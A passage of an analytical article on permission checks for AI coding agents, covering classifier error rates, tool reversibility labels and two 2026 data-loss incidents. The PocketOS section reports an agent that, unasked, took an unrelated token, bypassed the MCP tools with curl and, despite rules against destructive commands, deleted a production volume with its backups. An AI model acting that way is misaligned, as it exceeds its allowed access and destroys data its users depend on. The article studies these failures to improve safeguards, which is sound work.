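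*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests the same requests on Codex, Qwen Code and a November version of Claude Code. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that exceeded the user's authorization and blocked 19 of the 52 acceptable ones. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the permission checker approves.

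Even if those files are regenerable, the colleague would have to spend time and computing budget replacing them, and didn't agree to that. Across the three harnesses, 132 of the 143 excessive actions broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool's output. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating whose files the agent could touch, and in which part of the system, Claude Code's miss rate on the same actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its rate of wrongly blocking acceptable actions fell from 42% to 2%. In fresh runs with the added sentence, none of the agents proposed an action outside the limits.

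Their results for Codex show a risk for any permission system based on reversibility, because Codex's reviewer sometimes in effect treated easy repair as a substitute for permission. The reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 excessive actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. In 15 of those 16 cases, its stated reasons mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

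A command's text also may not show what it does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, which removes only the `build` folder in one project but deletes the source code and Git history in another because of what is in the makefile. They built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file, plus a harmless version of each task. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the harness approved everything.

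The classifier in this test ran on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's, so the exact rate may not apply to an ordinary installation. However, a stronger model would have the same difficulty whenever it receives identical text for the harmful tool and the harmless one.

The paper's own system, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to keep its effects. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there without network access, and records which files change. A model then compares those changes with the user's request, and Caper either keeps the result or restores the snapshot. When Caper replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier, using the same models, harm in the dangerous tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. In one case, the model blocked a database migration because it shrank the database from 32 to 20 kilobytes, a sign of possible data loss.

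The model blocked 1% of the harmless twins when it saw the effects of running the command, but 61.8% when Wu and colleagues had it predict the effects from the command and the files it referred to. It prevented about as much harm either way. Caper can undo changes only inside the container, so it gives no protection once a command has altered a remote service.

| Test of auto mode | Harmful or excessive actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
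|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' sessions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 81% | 31.9% of those the classifier reviewed |
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Wu and colleagues, harm hidden in a tool | 62.7% of 102 tasks ended in harm | 3.9% of 102 harmless twins |

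The classifier does well when the danger is visible in the command and badly when it depends on something outside the text, such as who owns a file or what a makefile contains. Whether data can be regenerated also often depends on something outside the text, as it does for the example project's test database.

### An unpredictable check

When auto mode first appeared, Willison objected to relying on AI to defend against hostile instructions, because such systems are "non-deterministic by nature": the same input can produce different decisions. Willison preferred a sandbox, which uses fixed rules to restrict the files and network connections an agent can use.

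Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's classifier the same 24 excessive actions three times, along with the original requests, and it approved 13, then 10, then 16. A developer who sees the classifier block a dangerous deletion once can't count on it to block the same deletion again. Even an instruction such as "don't push" can lapse, because the classifier rereads it from the conversation each time, and the harness may drop the message when it condenses a long session. The documentation recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

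Anthropic replies that auto mode should be compared with what people actually do. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying that for hostile instructions and data leaks, "the risks are far lower than the average human reviewer". The company made a similar argument in March, when it called the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The experiment with testers suggests that few people review that carefully.

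Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation. He plans to run agents where they can't access data or tools that could cause harm.

That approach predictably protects everything outside the sandbox, but not the files the agent needs for its work. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command can still delete the working directory, which holds the example project's uncommitted source code, test database and only `.env` file.

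## Reversibility Classes: labelling each tool before it is used

Auto mode's classifier judges each command as it arrives and may judge the same command differently the next time. A person could instead label each tool in advance with what it does and how to undo it. The harness would then look up the label and get the same result every time. But labels can be wrong, and even a correct label for a tool may not fit every use of it.

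### Read-only and destructive hints

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) already offer a simple set of labels. The protocol, MCP for short, is a standard through which programs called servers offer tools to an agent, for instance to query a database or send a message. A server's developer can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool:

| Hint | Meaning of "yes" | Default if missing |
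|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may do more than add things | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside parties | Yes |

The defaults are cautious, but many servers come without hints, and harnesses differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

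None of the hints covers recovery. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a tool is non-destructive if it makes only additive updates. Posting to a public channel therefore counts as non-destructive, although the disclosure can't be undone once people have read the message. Overwriting a file counts as destructive even if Git has a copy. The hints also describe the whole tool, so like the `rm` rule in the first section, they don't account for the target.

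The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires a harness to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a developer can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files anyway. The maintainers write that, in practice, most harnesses trust any server the user has installed. An interest group for the protocol is reviewing six proposals to change the hints, and one of its open questions is whether to allow hints that change at run time.

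### Five classes

In *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026), Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi propose Reversibility Classes, which describe how someone could undo a successful tool call.

| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act | Show staged changes in Git |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state can return | Act, then notify | Make a Git commit |
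| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Create a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Unstage changes in Git |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorisation | Run any write command on a database |

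The released software is a little more cautious. By default it asks about R2, R3 and R4, and leaves R0 and R1 to the harness's existing rules, which may still require a prompt.

A call belongs in R1 only if the earlier state has been recorded in full, the principal (whoever's authority the agent acts under) can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Suppose an agent changes a price in a shop's database. An audit log may contain the old price, but the change is not R1 if only an administrator can restore it, or if a customer has already bought the item at the new price.

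Regenerable data usually fits R2 better than R1. An agent that deletes `node_modules` without a copy cannot restore the exact folder, but reinstalling the packages produces an acceptable equivalent in a fairly predictable time. The suggested policy for R2 is to ask the user, so the scheme removes the prompt only if the user has already approved a time budget. The 12.5-minute rebuilding limit from the expected-loss rule would be a reasonable budget for each deletion.

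When a call has several effects, the worst one determines the class. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the message later. Incidental notifications are an exception, so if editing a shared document also sends an automatic email to colleagues, the class depends on the edit alone. This keeps routine edits out of R4, but Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary between disclosure and notification needs clearer guidance.

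### Arguments, unknown tools and saved copies

Unlike an MCP hint, a class can depend on a call's arguments. Each tool has a base class for its broadest effect, and an ordered list of rules can change the class for particular arguments. The first matching rule applies. If an argument is missing or matches no rule, the base class applies.

Waghmare and Sufi advise that a rule for lowering the class should describe a narrow form known to be safe, not merely check that dangerous words are absent. A database query that begins with `SELECT` normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data. The `rm` hook in the previous section checked only for known dangers.

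An unclassified tool defaults to R4 unless a trusted server supplies hints, which the software translates into a class. Read-only tools become R0, and any other open-world tools become R4. Of the rest, destructive tools become R3 and tools that only add things become R1. No combination of hints produces R2.

A harness can also lower a call to R1 by saving a copy first. Its operator must declare what the harness saves, how to restore it and how long the copy is kept, and the harness must confirm that the copy exists before the call runs. For example, if an agent wants to overwrite `.env`, the harness can copy the file to a safe place, confirm the copy and then allow the edit. If the disk is full and the copy fails, the call keeps its original class.

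This is a promising approach to irreplaceable data because it makes the file recoverable just before the agent puts it at risk. The classification software does not make copies or check that they are complete, so another system has to provide them, such as a filesystem like YoloFS that keeps snapshots of a whole session. A copy of one file also does not undo a call's other effects, so it cannot justify lowering the class of a payment, a change to access rights or a disclosure.

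### How far the labels agree

Waghmare and Sufi published a registry of draft labels for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, which they wrote with help from AI. It puts 333 tools in R0, 115 in R4 and only 88 in the three classes in between. They could verify hints for 481 of the tools. For 118 of those, about a quarter, the translated hints gave a different class from the registry.

That figure flatters the hints, because most of the tools only read data:

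| Registry class | Tools with verified hints | Hints give the same class |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 303 | 280 |
| R1 | 28 | 7 |
| R2 | 13 | 0 |
| R3 | 39 | 3 |
| R4 | 98 | 73 |

In the three middle classes, the hints match the registry for only 10 of 80 tools. The hints put 59 of those 80 in R4, mainly because of the rule for open-world tools. A harness that relied on hints would request approval for 41 tools that the registry puts below the approval threshold, and would not request it for 20 that the registry puts above it. The registry lists ten of those 20 as irreversible, although their own developers labelled them read-only.

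The comparison doesn't show which labels are right. To check the registry, Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, leaving out two for lack of evidence. Sufi's ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. This was not an independent test, since Sufi is a co-author and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. At least one of those proposed ratings was wrong, because it put a browser search tool in R0 even though the tool has an option that writes the results to a file.

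The disagreement over R1 matters most, because that class lets an agent change something without asking. Of the 31 tools that the registry puts in R1, the review kept one there and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who would have to reverse it, so two people could agree about what a tool does and still choose different classes.

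### Replaying recorded runs

To estimate how the classes would work as permission rules, Waghmare and Sufi applied them to 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The runs came from AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in their data, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. They counted the tool calls for which each policy would have required approval.

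The full scheme includes a session guard. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises a call to R4 if it could send data out and the user has not approved the destination. The attack succeeded in 47 of the 949 runs with hidden instructions, and Waghmare and Sufi could link the success to a particular action in 29 of those 47.

| Policy | Prompts in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack actions covered, of 29 |
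|---|---|---|
| Ask only about the most severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before every write | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility Classes, web visits as ordinary reads | 1,891 | 18 |
| Reversibility Classes with the session guard | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, with saved copies | 1,903 | 29 |
| Earlier version that put every web visit in R4 | 1,911 | 29 |

The guard covered 11 more attack actions than a rule requiring confirmation before every write. All 11 depend on treating a web visit as a possible leak, which is reasonable because an agent can put private data in the address it requests. If web visits count as ordinary reads, the guard covers 18 actions, the same number as the simpler rule. The improvement therefore comes from recognising another way data can leak, and distinguishing degrees of reversibility adds nothing to it.

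The scheme also doesn't reduce the number of prompts. In the ordinary runs, it would have produced nine more than the write rule, and either policy would have averaged about 1.57 per run. Of the 770 ordinary runs that succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt. Saved copies barely helped, because only 15 of the 59 recorded additions to files met the conditions, and only one of those 15 was in an ordinary run. Saved copies would probably help a programming agent far more, since it spends much of its time editing private files, but the replay includes no programming tasks.

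The replay also doesn't show that the scheme reduces harm, because nobody answered the prompts. At the 13.6% refusal rate from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, 29 prompts would stop about four attacks. The agent might try something else after a refusal, but the replay continues with the recorded calls.

### Undo commands that lose something

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether particular changes could be undone, using small files, Git projects, databases and web pages made for the purpose.

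| Action and class | Situation | Result of the undo |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file, R1 with a saved copy | Nobody has edited it since | Restores the file |
| Edit a file, R1 with a saved copy | A colleague has edited another paragraph | **Erases the colleague's edit** |
| Make a Git commit, R1 | Ordinary commit | Restores the earlier state |
| Make a Git commit, R1 | A merge was in progress | **Loses the merge markers** |
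| Create a table, R2 | The table is still empty | Restores the database |
| Create a table, R2 | Someone has added a row | **Deletes the new row** |
| Update a database row, R4 | The harness saved the old value | Restores the row |

Results that don't fit the class are in bold, but the last row doesn't fit its class either, since it shows a successful recovery from an "irreversible" action.

If an agent changes one paragraph of a document and a colleague then changes another, restoring the whole file from the harness's saved copy removes the colleague's work along with the agent's mistake. This happened with all four test files in the file experiment. A three-way merge avoids the loss by comparing the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, then removing only the agent's change. If the two edits affect the same line, the merge stops and leaves the file alone. A simpler guard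 restores the file only if nobody has changed it since the agent did.

The database experiment is worse in one respect, because a test can easily miss the damage. An agent creates a table, somebody adds a row, and the harness undoes the agent's action by dropping the table, which deletes the row too. The database is then identical to the one the agent started with, so a test that compares only those two states would pass. A proper test also has to check whether later work survived.

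No permission rule can settle this, because the rule runs before the later edits are made. The risk increases the longer the mistake goes unnoticed and the more people and agents use the data. In the first section's example, deleting a day's committed work had an expected loss of only 0.12 minutes. If restoring the copy also destroyed an hour of a colleague's later edits, the expected loss would be 1.3 minutes, enough to justify a prompt. So a harness that lets agents act freely because it has saved copies also needs a safe way to restore them.

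Git commits have a similar problem. The documented way to undo one is a soft reset, which moves the branch back by one commit and leaves the files unchanged. If a colleague has added a commit in the meantime, the reset removes that commit from the branch instead of the agent's, though the colleague's file stays on disk.

The soft reset can also fail when nobody else is involved. While a developer is merging two branches, Git keeps marker files that record the merge. If an agent commits at that point and then undoes the commit, the branch and the files return to their earlier state, but the markers don't come back. The developer's next commit would then be an ordinary one, with no link to the merged branch. A harness could easily check for the markers before treating a commit as restorable, but a label on the commit tool can't express that condition without a rule that looks at the project.

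Closing a browser tab depends even more on circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into several kinds of web form, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own restore function:

| Draft | Chromium 158 | Firefox 160 | Safari 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Survives | Survives | Lost |
| Plain text box, saved locally by the page | Survives | Survives | Survives |
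| Rich-text editor, not saved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Opening the page's address again instead of restoring the tab lost the unsaved plain text in all three browsers. The tests controlled Safari differently from the others, so the differences may not come from the browsers alone. The registry puts closing the browser in R3 and Sufi's review put it in R4, but either label can be too lenient, or too strict, as when an agent closes a tab with no draft in it and loses nothing.

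Recoverability therefore depends on the data, the copies that exist, who can restore them and what has happened since. A tool's name gives a reasonable starting point, but the harness needs to check these conditions when the agent calls the tool, and again before anyone undoes the call. Waghmare and Sufi recommend that each label state what the tool affects, what someone must save, how to recover and when that method works. Other people can then test the label, as in the Git experiment.

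These cases were chosen deliberately, so they don't show how often undo commands fail in practice. The later edits also came one at a time. If a colleague saves a file between the harness's check and its restore, even a guarded restore might overwrite the new version.

### POLAR's search for a way back

POLAR, Kang and colleagues' October 2026 system for scoring tool calls, searches for a specific sequence of actions that would undo a call. It uses an ontology, a structured description of what the tools do and how they relate, which a person writes for each area of work. It also keeps a record of the current state, which it rebuilds at every turn from the database and the calls that have already run.

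The ontology contains five kinds of statement about a tool, and each gives a score between 0 and 1:

| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses it | w |
| It is reversible while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool partly makes up for it, at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something for good | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

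Here w is the author's confidence in the statement. For example, with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 10%, a partial remedy scores 0.855. Before a call that would change something, POLAR works backwards through the proposed actions, looks for a remedy for each and scores the whole sequence of remedies by its weakest step. A single irreversible step brings the score to zero, even if the others are easy to undo. POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

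POLAR's scale is continuous in principle, but the 979 sequences it approved in one set of records had only four scores (1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81), so in practice it was about as coarse as Reversibility Classes. When an action can be only partly remedied, POLAR lets an agent take it if the loss is small enough, while Reversibility Classes suggests that the agent ask first or stay within an approved budget.

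Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks. It improved the average score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, the four weaker models' scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the stronger models' scores fell. On retail tasks, the score of the largest model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there because the ontology lists them as having outside effects, although a customer may well have asked for them.

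The gains also may not have come from the search for a remedy. The airline ontology contains no exact reversals, since rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number. When Kang and colleagues allowed POLAR to use only exact reversals, it blocked nearly every change, and the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Refusing almost every change may work just as well for a weak agent that often makes changes it shouldn't.

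The score measures completed tasks, not prevented damage. POLAR blocked 1,745 decisions across the runs, but nobody labelled them as harmful or harmless. The experiments also didn't carry out any of the remedies POLAR found. POLAR checks remedies against the state before the action, without simulating the state afterwards, so a remedy that looks complete could still fail. If the ontology's author forgets to record an outside effect but lists a way to reverse the tool's action, POLAR may approve a call that nobody can undo.

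Unlike a fixed label, POLAR accounts for the situation through its record of the current state. But it looks for the remedy before the action, so it has the same difficulty with later edits as any other advance check.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses reversibility labels for a different purpose, sorting actions by how easily an agent can change course when the user revises a request halfway through. Its four classes are idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. The paper calls an action idempotent if it changes nothing, whereas MCP uses the word for an action that has no further effect when repeated, so deleting a file would qualify under MCP's definition.

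Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. This makes sense if the email gave a party date that has since changed, but a correction can't undo the disclosure of a password, and Waghmare and Sufi put any such disclosure in R4. Zhai and colleagues also give creating and deleting a file as an example of exact opposites, but that holds only until somebody else writes in the file.

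## Two deletions of live data: a linked folder and a cloud volume

Labels such as Reversibility Classes describe what a tool does to its target, so they help little when the agent is wrong about what the target is. In two cases from 2026, an agent tried to remove what looked like part of a test setup and deleted live data. On a Windows computer, the deletion followed links out of a test folder. At a small software company, the agent sent a cloud provider a deletion request with the identifier of a disk that held production data, which paying customers rely on.

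### The mirror folder

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds from a live project for analysing historical stock-options data. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent had completed most of its repairs successfully and deleted the files while rebuilding a testing environment.

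The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. According to the developer's analysis, the script followed the junctions and deleted the files in the linked folders, but left the junctions themselves in place. The script logged 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were files in the old mirror, which it was supposed to delete.

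The agent then told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something, but the script had already finished. The script deleted roughly 540 files a second, so a developer who noticed the problem after ten seconds would still have lost thousands of files.

The deletion also reached the `.git` folder, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a server. SC Media UK describes the project's history as unrecoverable.

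Nearly everything known about this incident comes from the developer. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* uses the word "allegedly" and notes that the Reddit post has since disappeared. SC Media UK's article summarizes TechRadar's, so it isn't independent corroboration. Antipov writes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The figure of 48,218 is the log's total minus the mirror's own files, so it is accurate only if the developer sorted the files correctly. The mechanism is easier to believe, because anyone can reproduce it with two folders and a link.

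### How a recursive deletion leaves its folder

A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that stores a path instead of content. A program that opens the link gets whatever is at that path. A junction works the same way on Windows, but only for folders. Links save space because a mirror can link to a large data folder instead of copying it.

Suppose the live project is in `C:\options`, the mirror is in `C:\mirror`, and `C:\mirror\prices` is a junction to `C:\options\prices`. A program can then reach the same file through either `C:\options\prices\2019.csv` or `C:\mirror\prices\2019.csv`.

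A simple recursive deletion of `C:\mirror` works like this:

1. List everything in the folder.
2. Delete each file.
3. For each subfolder, start again at step 1.
4. Delete the folder once it is empty.

The problem starts at step 3. If the program checks whether `C:\mirror\prices` is a folder, Windows returns yes. The program then lists the contents of `C:\options\prices` and deletes them, under names that all begin with `C:\mirror`. A developer reading those names as they scrolled past would see nothing wrong.

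A safe program checks whether each entry is a link before going inside it. If it is, the program deletes the link and leaves the target alone. The check has to cover both junctions and symbolic links, because Windows records them as different types and a test for one can miss the other.

The standard `rm -rf` command on Linux does this, so `rm -rf mirror` would remove a symbolic link without deleting the data it points to. But `rm -rf mirror/prices/*` would delete the data, because the shell replaces the asterisk with the names of the files behind the link before `rm` starts, and `rm` treats them as ordinary files. An agent that writes its own deletion script has to reproduce the standard tool's precautions and may miss some of them.

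Folders treated as disposable often contain links to live work. For instance, `npm link` puts a link in `node_modules` to a package that the developer is editing elsewhere. A careless recursive deletion of `node_modules` could therefore erase uncommitted source code in another project.

### What resolving paths would catch

Resolving a path means replacing every link in it with the place the link leads to, which gives the data's real location. Whether this would have prevented the loss depends on which paths the harness resolves:

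| Check before the deletion | Result for the example mirror |
|---|---|
| Resolve the folder that the command names | **Passes**, because `C:\mirror` is an ordinary folder |
| Resolve every item inside the folder | Stops, because some items are really in `C:\options` |
| Delete links without going through them | Deletes the mirror and nothing else |
| Count the files and compare with the expected number | Stops if someone knows roughly how many to expect |

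A harness would most naturally resolve the folder named in the command, since that is the only path given. This detects a target that is itself a link, but misses links inside the folder. When the agent runs a script, the command may contain only the script's name, not the target.

A sandbox avoids that problem if it lets the script write only inside `C:\mirror`, because the operating system then checks each file's real location when the script tries to delete it. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs. The boundary would also have to be narrower than usual, because a sandbox that lets the agent write anywhere in the live project would have allowed the same deletions.

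Resolving every path doesn't always show which files a deletion will remove. On Linux, an administrator can use a bind mount to make a folder appear in a second place without a link. The second path resolves to itself, but deleting its contents deletes the originals, so the harness also has to check the system's list of mounts. Another program might also replace a folder with a link after the check but before the deletion.

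Hard links raise a different problem because a hard link is a second name for the same file. Deleting either name is usually harmless, since the data remains available under the other. But if an agent overwrites the file's contents under one name, they usually change under the other too.

Path resolution doesn't help when an agent has the right location but is wrong about what it contains. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent mistook a user's home directory, which has a valid path, for a temporary backup.

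### Was the mirror regenerable?

The mirror itself probably met all four conditions from the first section. The live project supplied the inputs, a script could copy them, the copying was presumably quick, and the developer had asked for it. A regenerability rule would have allowed the deletion. That would have been correct for the 7,332 files that were really in the mirror, but the folder's role as a copy was misleading.

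The mirror counted as regenerable because the original still existed, but the mistake destroyed the original. The expected-loss rule gives very different results depending on whether it accounts for this. If it does not, it might assume that rebuilding the mirror takes 5 minutes and works 99% of the time, and that setting it up by hand takes a working day (480 minutes). If one deletion in fifty is a mistake, the expected loss is 0.02 × (0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 480), or about 0.2 minutes. A prompt takes 0.25 minutes, so the harness allows the deletion.

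Now suppose the mistake is following the junctions. The chance of a rebuild is then zero, and the loss is the whole project. If the project represents 40 days of work, the expected loss is 0.02 × 19,200, or 384 minutes. The harness should ask unless fewer than one such deletion in 76,800 goes wrong. It has to apply this rule to every file that the command would remove, not just to the folder that the user wants to replace.

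### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its production database on a volume at Railway, a cloud provider. A volume is a disk that keeps its contents when the server using it restarts. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the data loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026).

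A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing changes. It found that two credentials didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API. The request deleted the production database and the volume's backups within nine seconds.

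| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent deletes the volume. Within ten minutes, Crane contacts Railway's chief executive on the social network X. |
| Saturday 25 April | Drivers arrive to collect cars, and the rental companies have no record of their bookings. PocketOS restores a backup that is three months old. Crane publishes the account. |
| Sunday 26 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data. |
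| Friday 1 May | Railway lists undoable API deletions in its public log of changes. |

Reports disagree about the first date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on 25 April. But Crane calls 23 April the day before the incident and describes a loss on a Friday afternoon, which points to Friday, 24 April. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also gives 24 April. Crane's post, as shown in Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, is dated 25 April and says the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon".

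The date of the recovery is slightly less certain. Leib puts the announcement on Sunday, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces it with the date 27 April, a Monday. Time zones probably explain the difference, since a message sent on Sunday evening in the United States would carry Monday's date in Europe.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's account, 30 hours is the time between the deletion and the post, and customers could use the service again by then, with three months of records missing. Those records came back after about two days.

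When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one fits the events. The agent's task was labeled "staging", which gave no information about the volume.

Staging databases are often regenerable, so a rule based on the label would have allowed the deletion. If the rule had required the agent to look up the volume's identifier and list the services using it, the agent would have found the production database.

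### A token with too much authority

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete volumes. In the post, Crane blames Railway for giving every token full access to the API. Abdelwahab disputes part of this in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and a project token could be limited to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the entire account, though Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's interface made this the easiest kind to create.

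A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss, because Railway would have rejected the request. But Abdelwahab's list of ordinary tokens doesn't include one limited to a type of operation, such as managing domains. A token created to change the production site's domains could probably still have deleted its database, so Crane's complaint is partly right.

The agent also bypassed the places where a warning might have appeared. Railway's dashboard has a confirmation step, and its MCP server offers agents a fixed set of tools, but the agent used `curl`, a general program for sending web requests. If a harness had labelled Railway's own deletion tool as irreversible, the label would not have applied to `curl`. The agent ran the deletion despite directions to avoid destructive commands in both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules.

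### Copies that the same action can destroy

PocketOS had recent backups, and an agent or harness that checked for them before the deletion would have found them. They offered no protection, because Railway deleted them along with the volume. Railway's documentation had already warned that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. A customer, tlonny, had also raised the danger in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. tlonny often wiped test volumes and was afraid of wiping production by mistake one day and losing the backups too.

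A copy makes data recoverable only if the copy survives the action that destroys the original. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone wrongly deletes a volume, and a 5% chance that its backup is unusable. If the deletion can't affect the backup, the yearly chance of losing both is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. If the deletion also removes the backup, the chance is 2%, the same as with no backup.

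Whether a copy is independent therefore depends on the action. Git history protects a source file from a bad edit or from `rm -rf src`, but not from a script that deletes the whole project, as the developer with the mirror discovered. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for PostgreSQL users, describes several kinds of copy that also differ in which actions they protect against. The table assumes that nobody cancels the deletion in time.

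| Copy | Someone corrupts some rows | Someone deletes the volume | Someone deletes the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup of the volume | Survives | **Lost** | **Lost** |
| Continuous archive of changes | Survives | **Lost** | **Lost** |
| Exported copy in the project's own storage | Survives | Survives | **Lost** |
| Exported copy outside Railway | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The guide recommends a scheduled export as a copy that survives anything that happens to the project. But the first step in its instructions is to create a storage bucket inside the same project, and it mentions storage outside Railway only as an alternative. In the forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, a user called domehane points out that deleting a project also deletes its buckets, although Railway allows 48 hours to reverse the deletion.

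A harness should also check what else the agent's credentials allow. The token in the PocketOS case gave access to everything in the account, so the agent might have been able to delete even a copy in a second Railway project with its next request. A copy with another provider is safer, as long as its password isn't in a file the agent can read.

The age of the copy also matters. PocketOS's three-month-old backup survived, so everything up to late January was recoverable, but the newer bookings appeared to be gone. A rule that required only an independent copy would have allowed the deletion. Railway's guide recommends practising a restore and recording how long it took and how old the copy was. A harness needs both numbers to estimate the harm from a mistaken deletion.

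### A copy that PocketOS didn't know about

The data turned out to be recoverable. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" in another location for all its customers, in case of events such as a hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. He also writes that the deletion made PocketOS's own backups "look unavailable", which suggests they may have survived in some form. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that the company restored PocketOS's backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Neither account makes clear which copy the data came from.

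The eventual recovery of the data should carry little weight in a permission rule. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything. Another customer had made the same API call eleven days before PocketOS's agent did. antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, describes trying to fix a conflict between two volumes and deleting the wrong one, which contained production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread doesn't mention any recovery. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and that publicity may have helped PocketOS get its data back.

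A harness should treat data as having no copy if only the provider's staff can reach the copy and they might say it doesn't exist. The same condition of authority applies to rebuilding data.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a better safeguard. When a program deletes a volume through the API, Railway now keeps it for 48 hours, as it already did for deletions through the dashboard, so nobody has to determine in advance whether the data is regenerable. This would have helped PocketOS, where Crane discovered the loss within minutes. But someone who deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, misses Railway's email with a restore link, and notices the loss at 9 a.m. on Monday is 15 hours too late.

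The delay also doesn't seem to cover every way of losing the data. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported accidentally replacing a production volume on 7 May, after Railway had made the change. According to the reply, the 48 hours apply to deleting a volume, not to wiping one. An agent that wipes a volume without deleting it could therefore still cause a permanent loss. Railway has said it is separating backups from volumes so that deleting a volume can't remove its backups.

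### Rebuilding the server without its data

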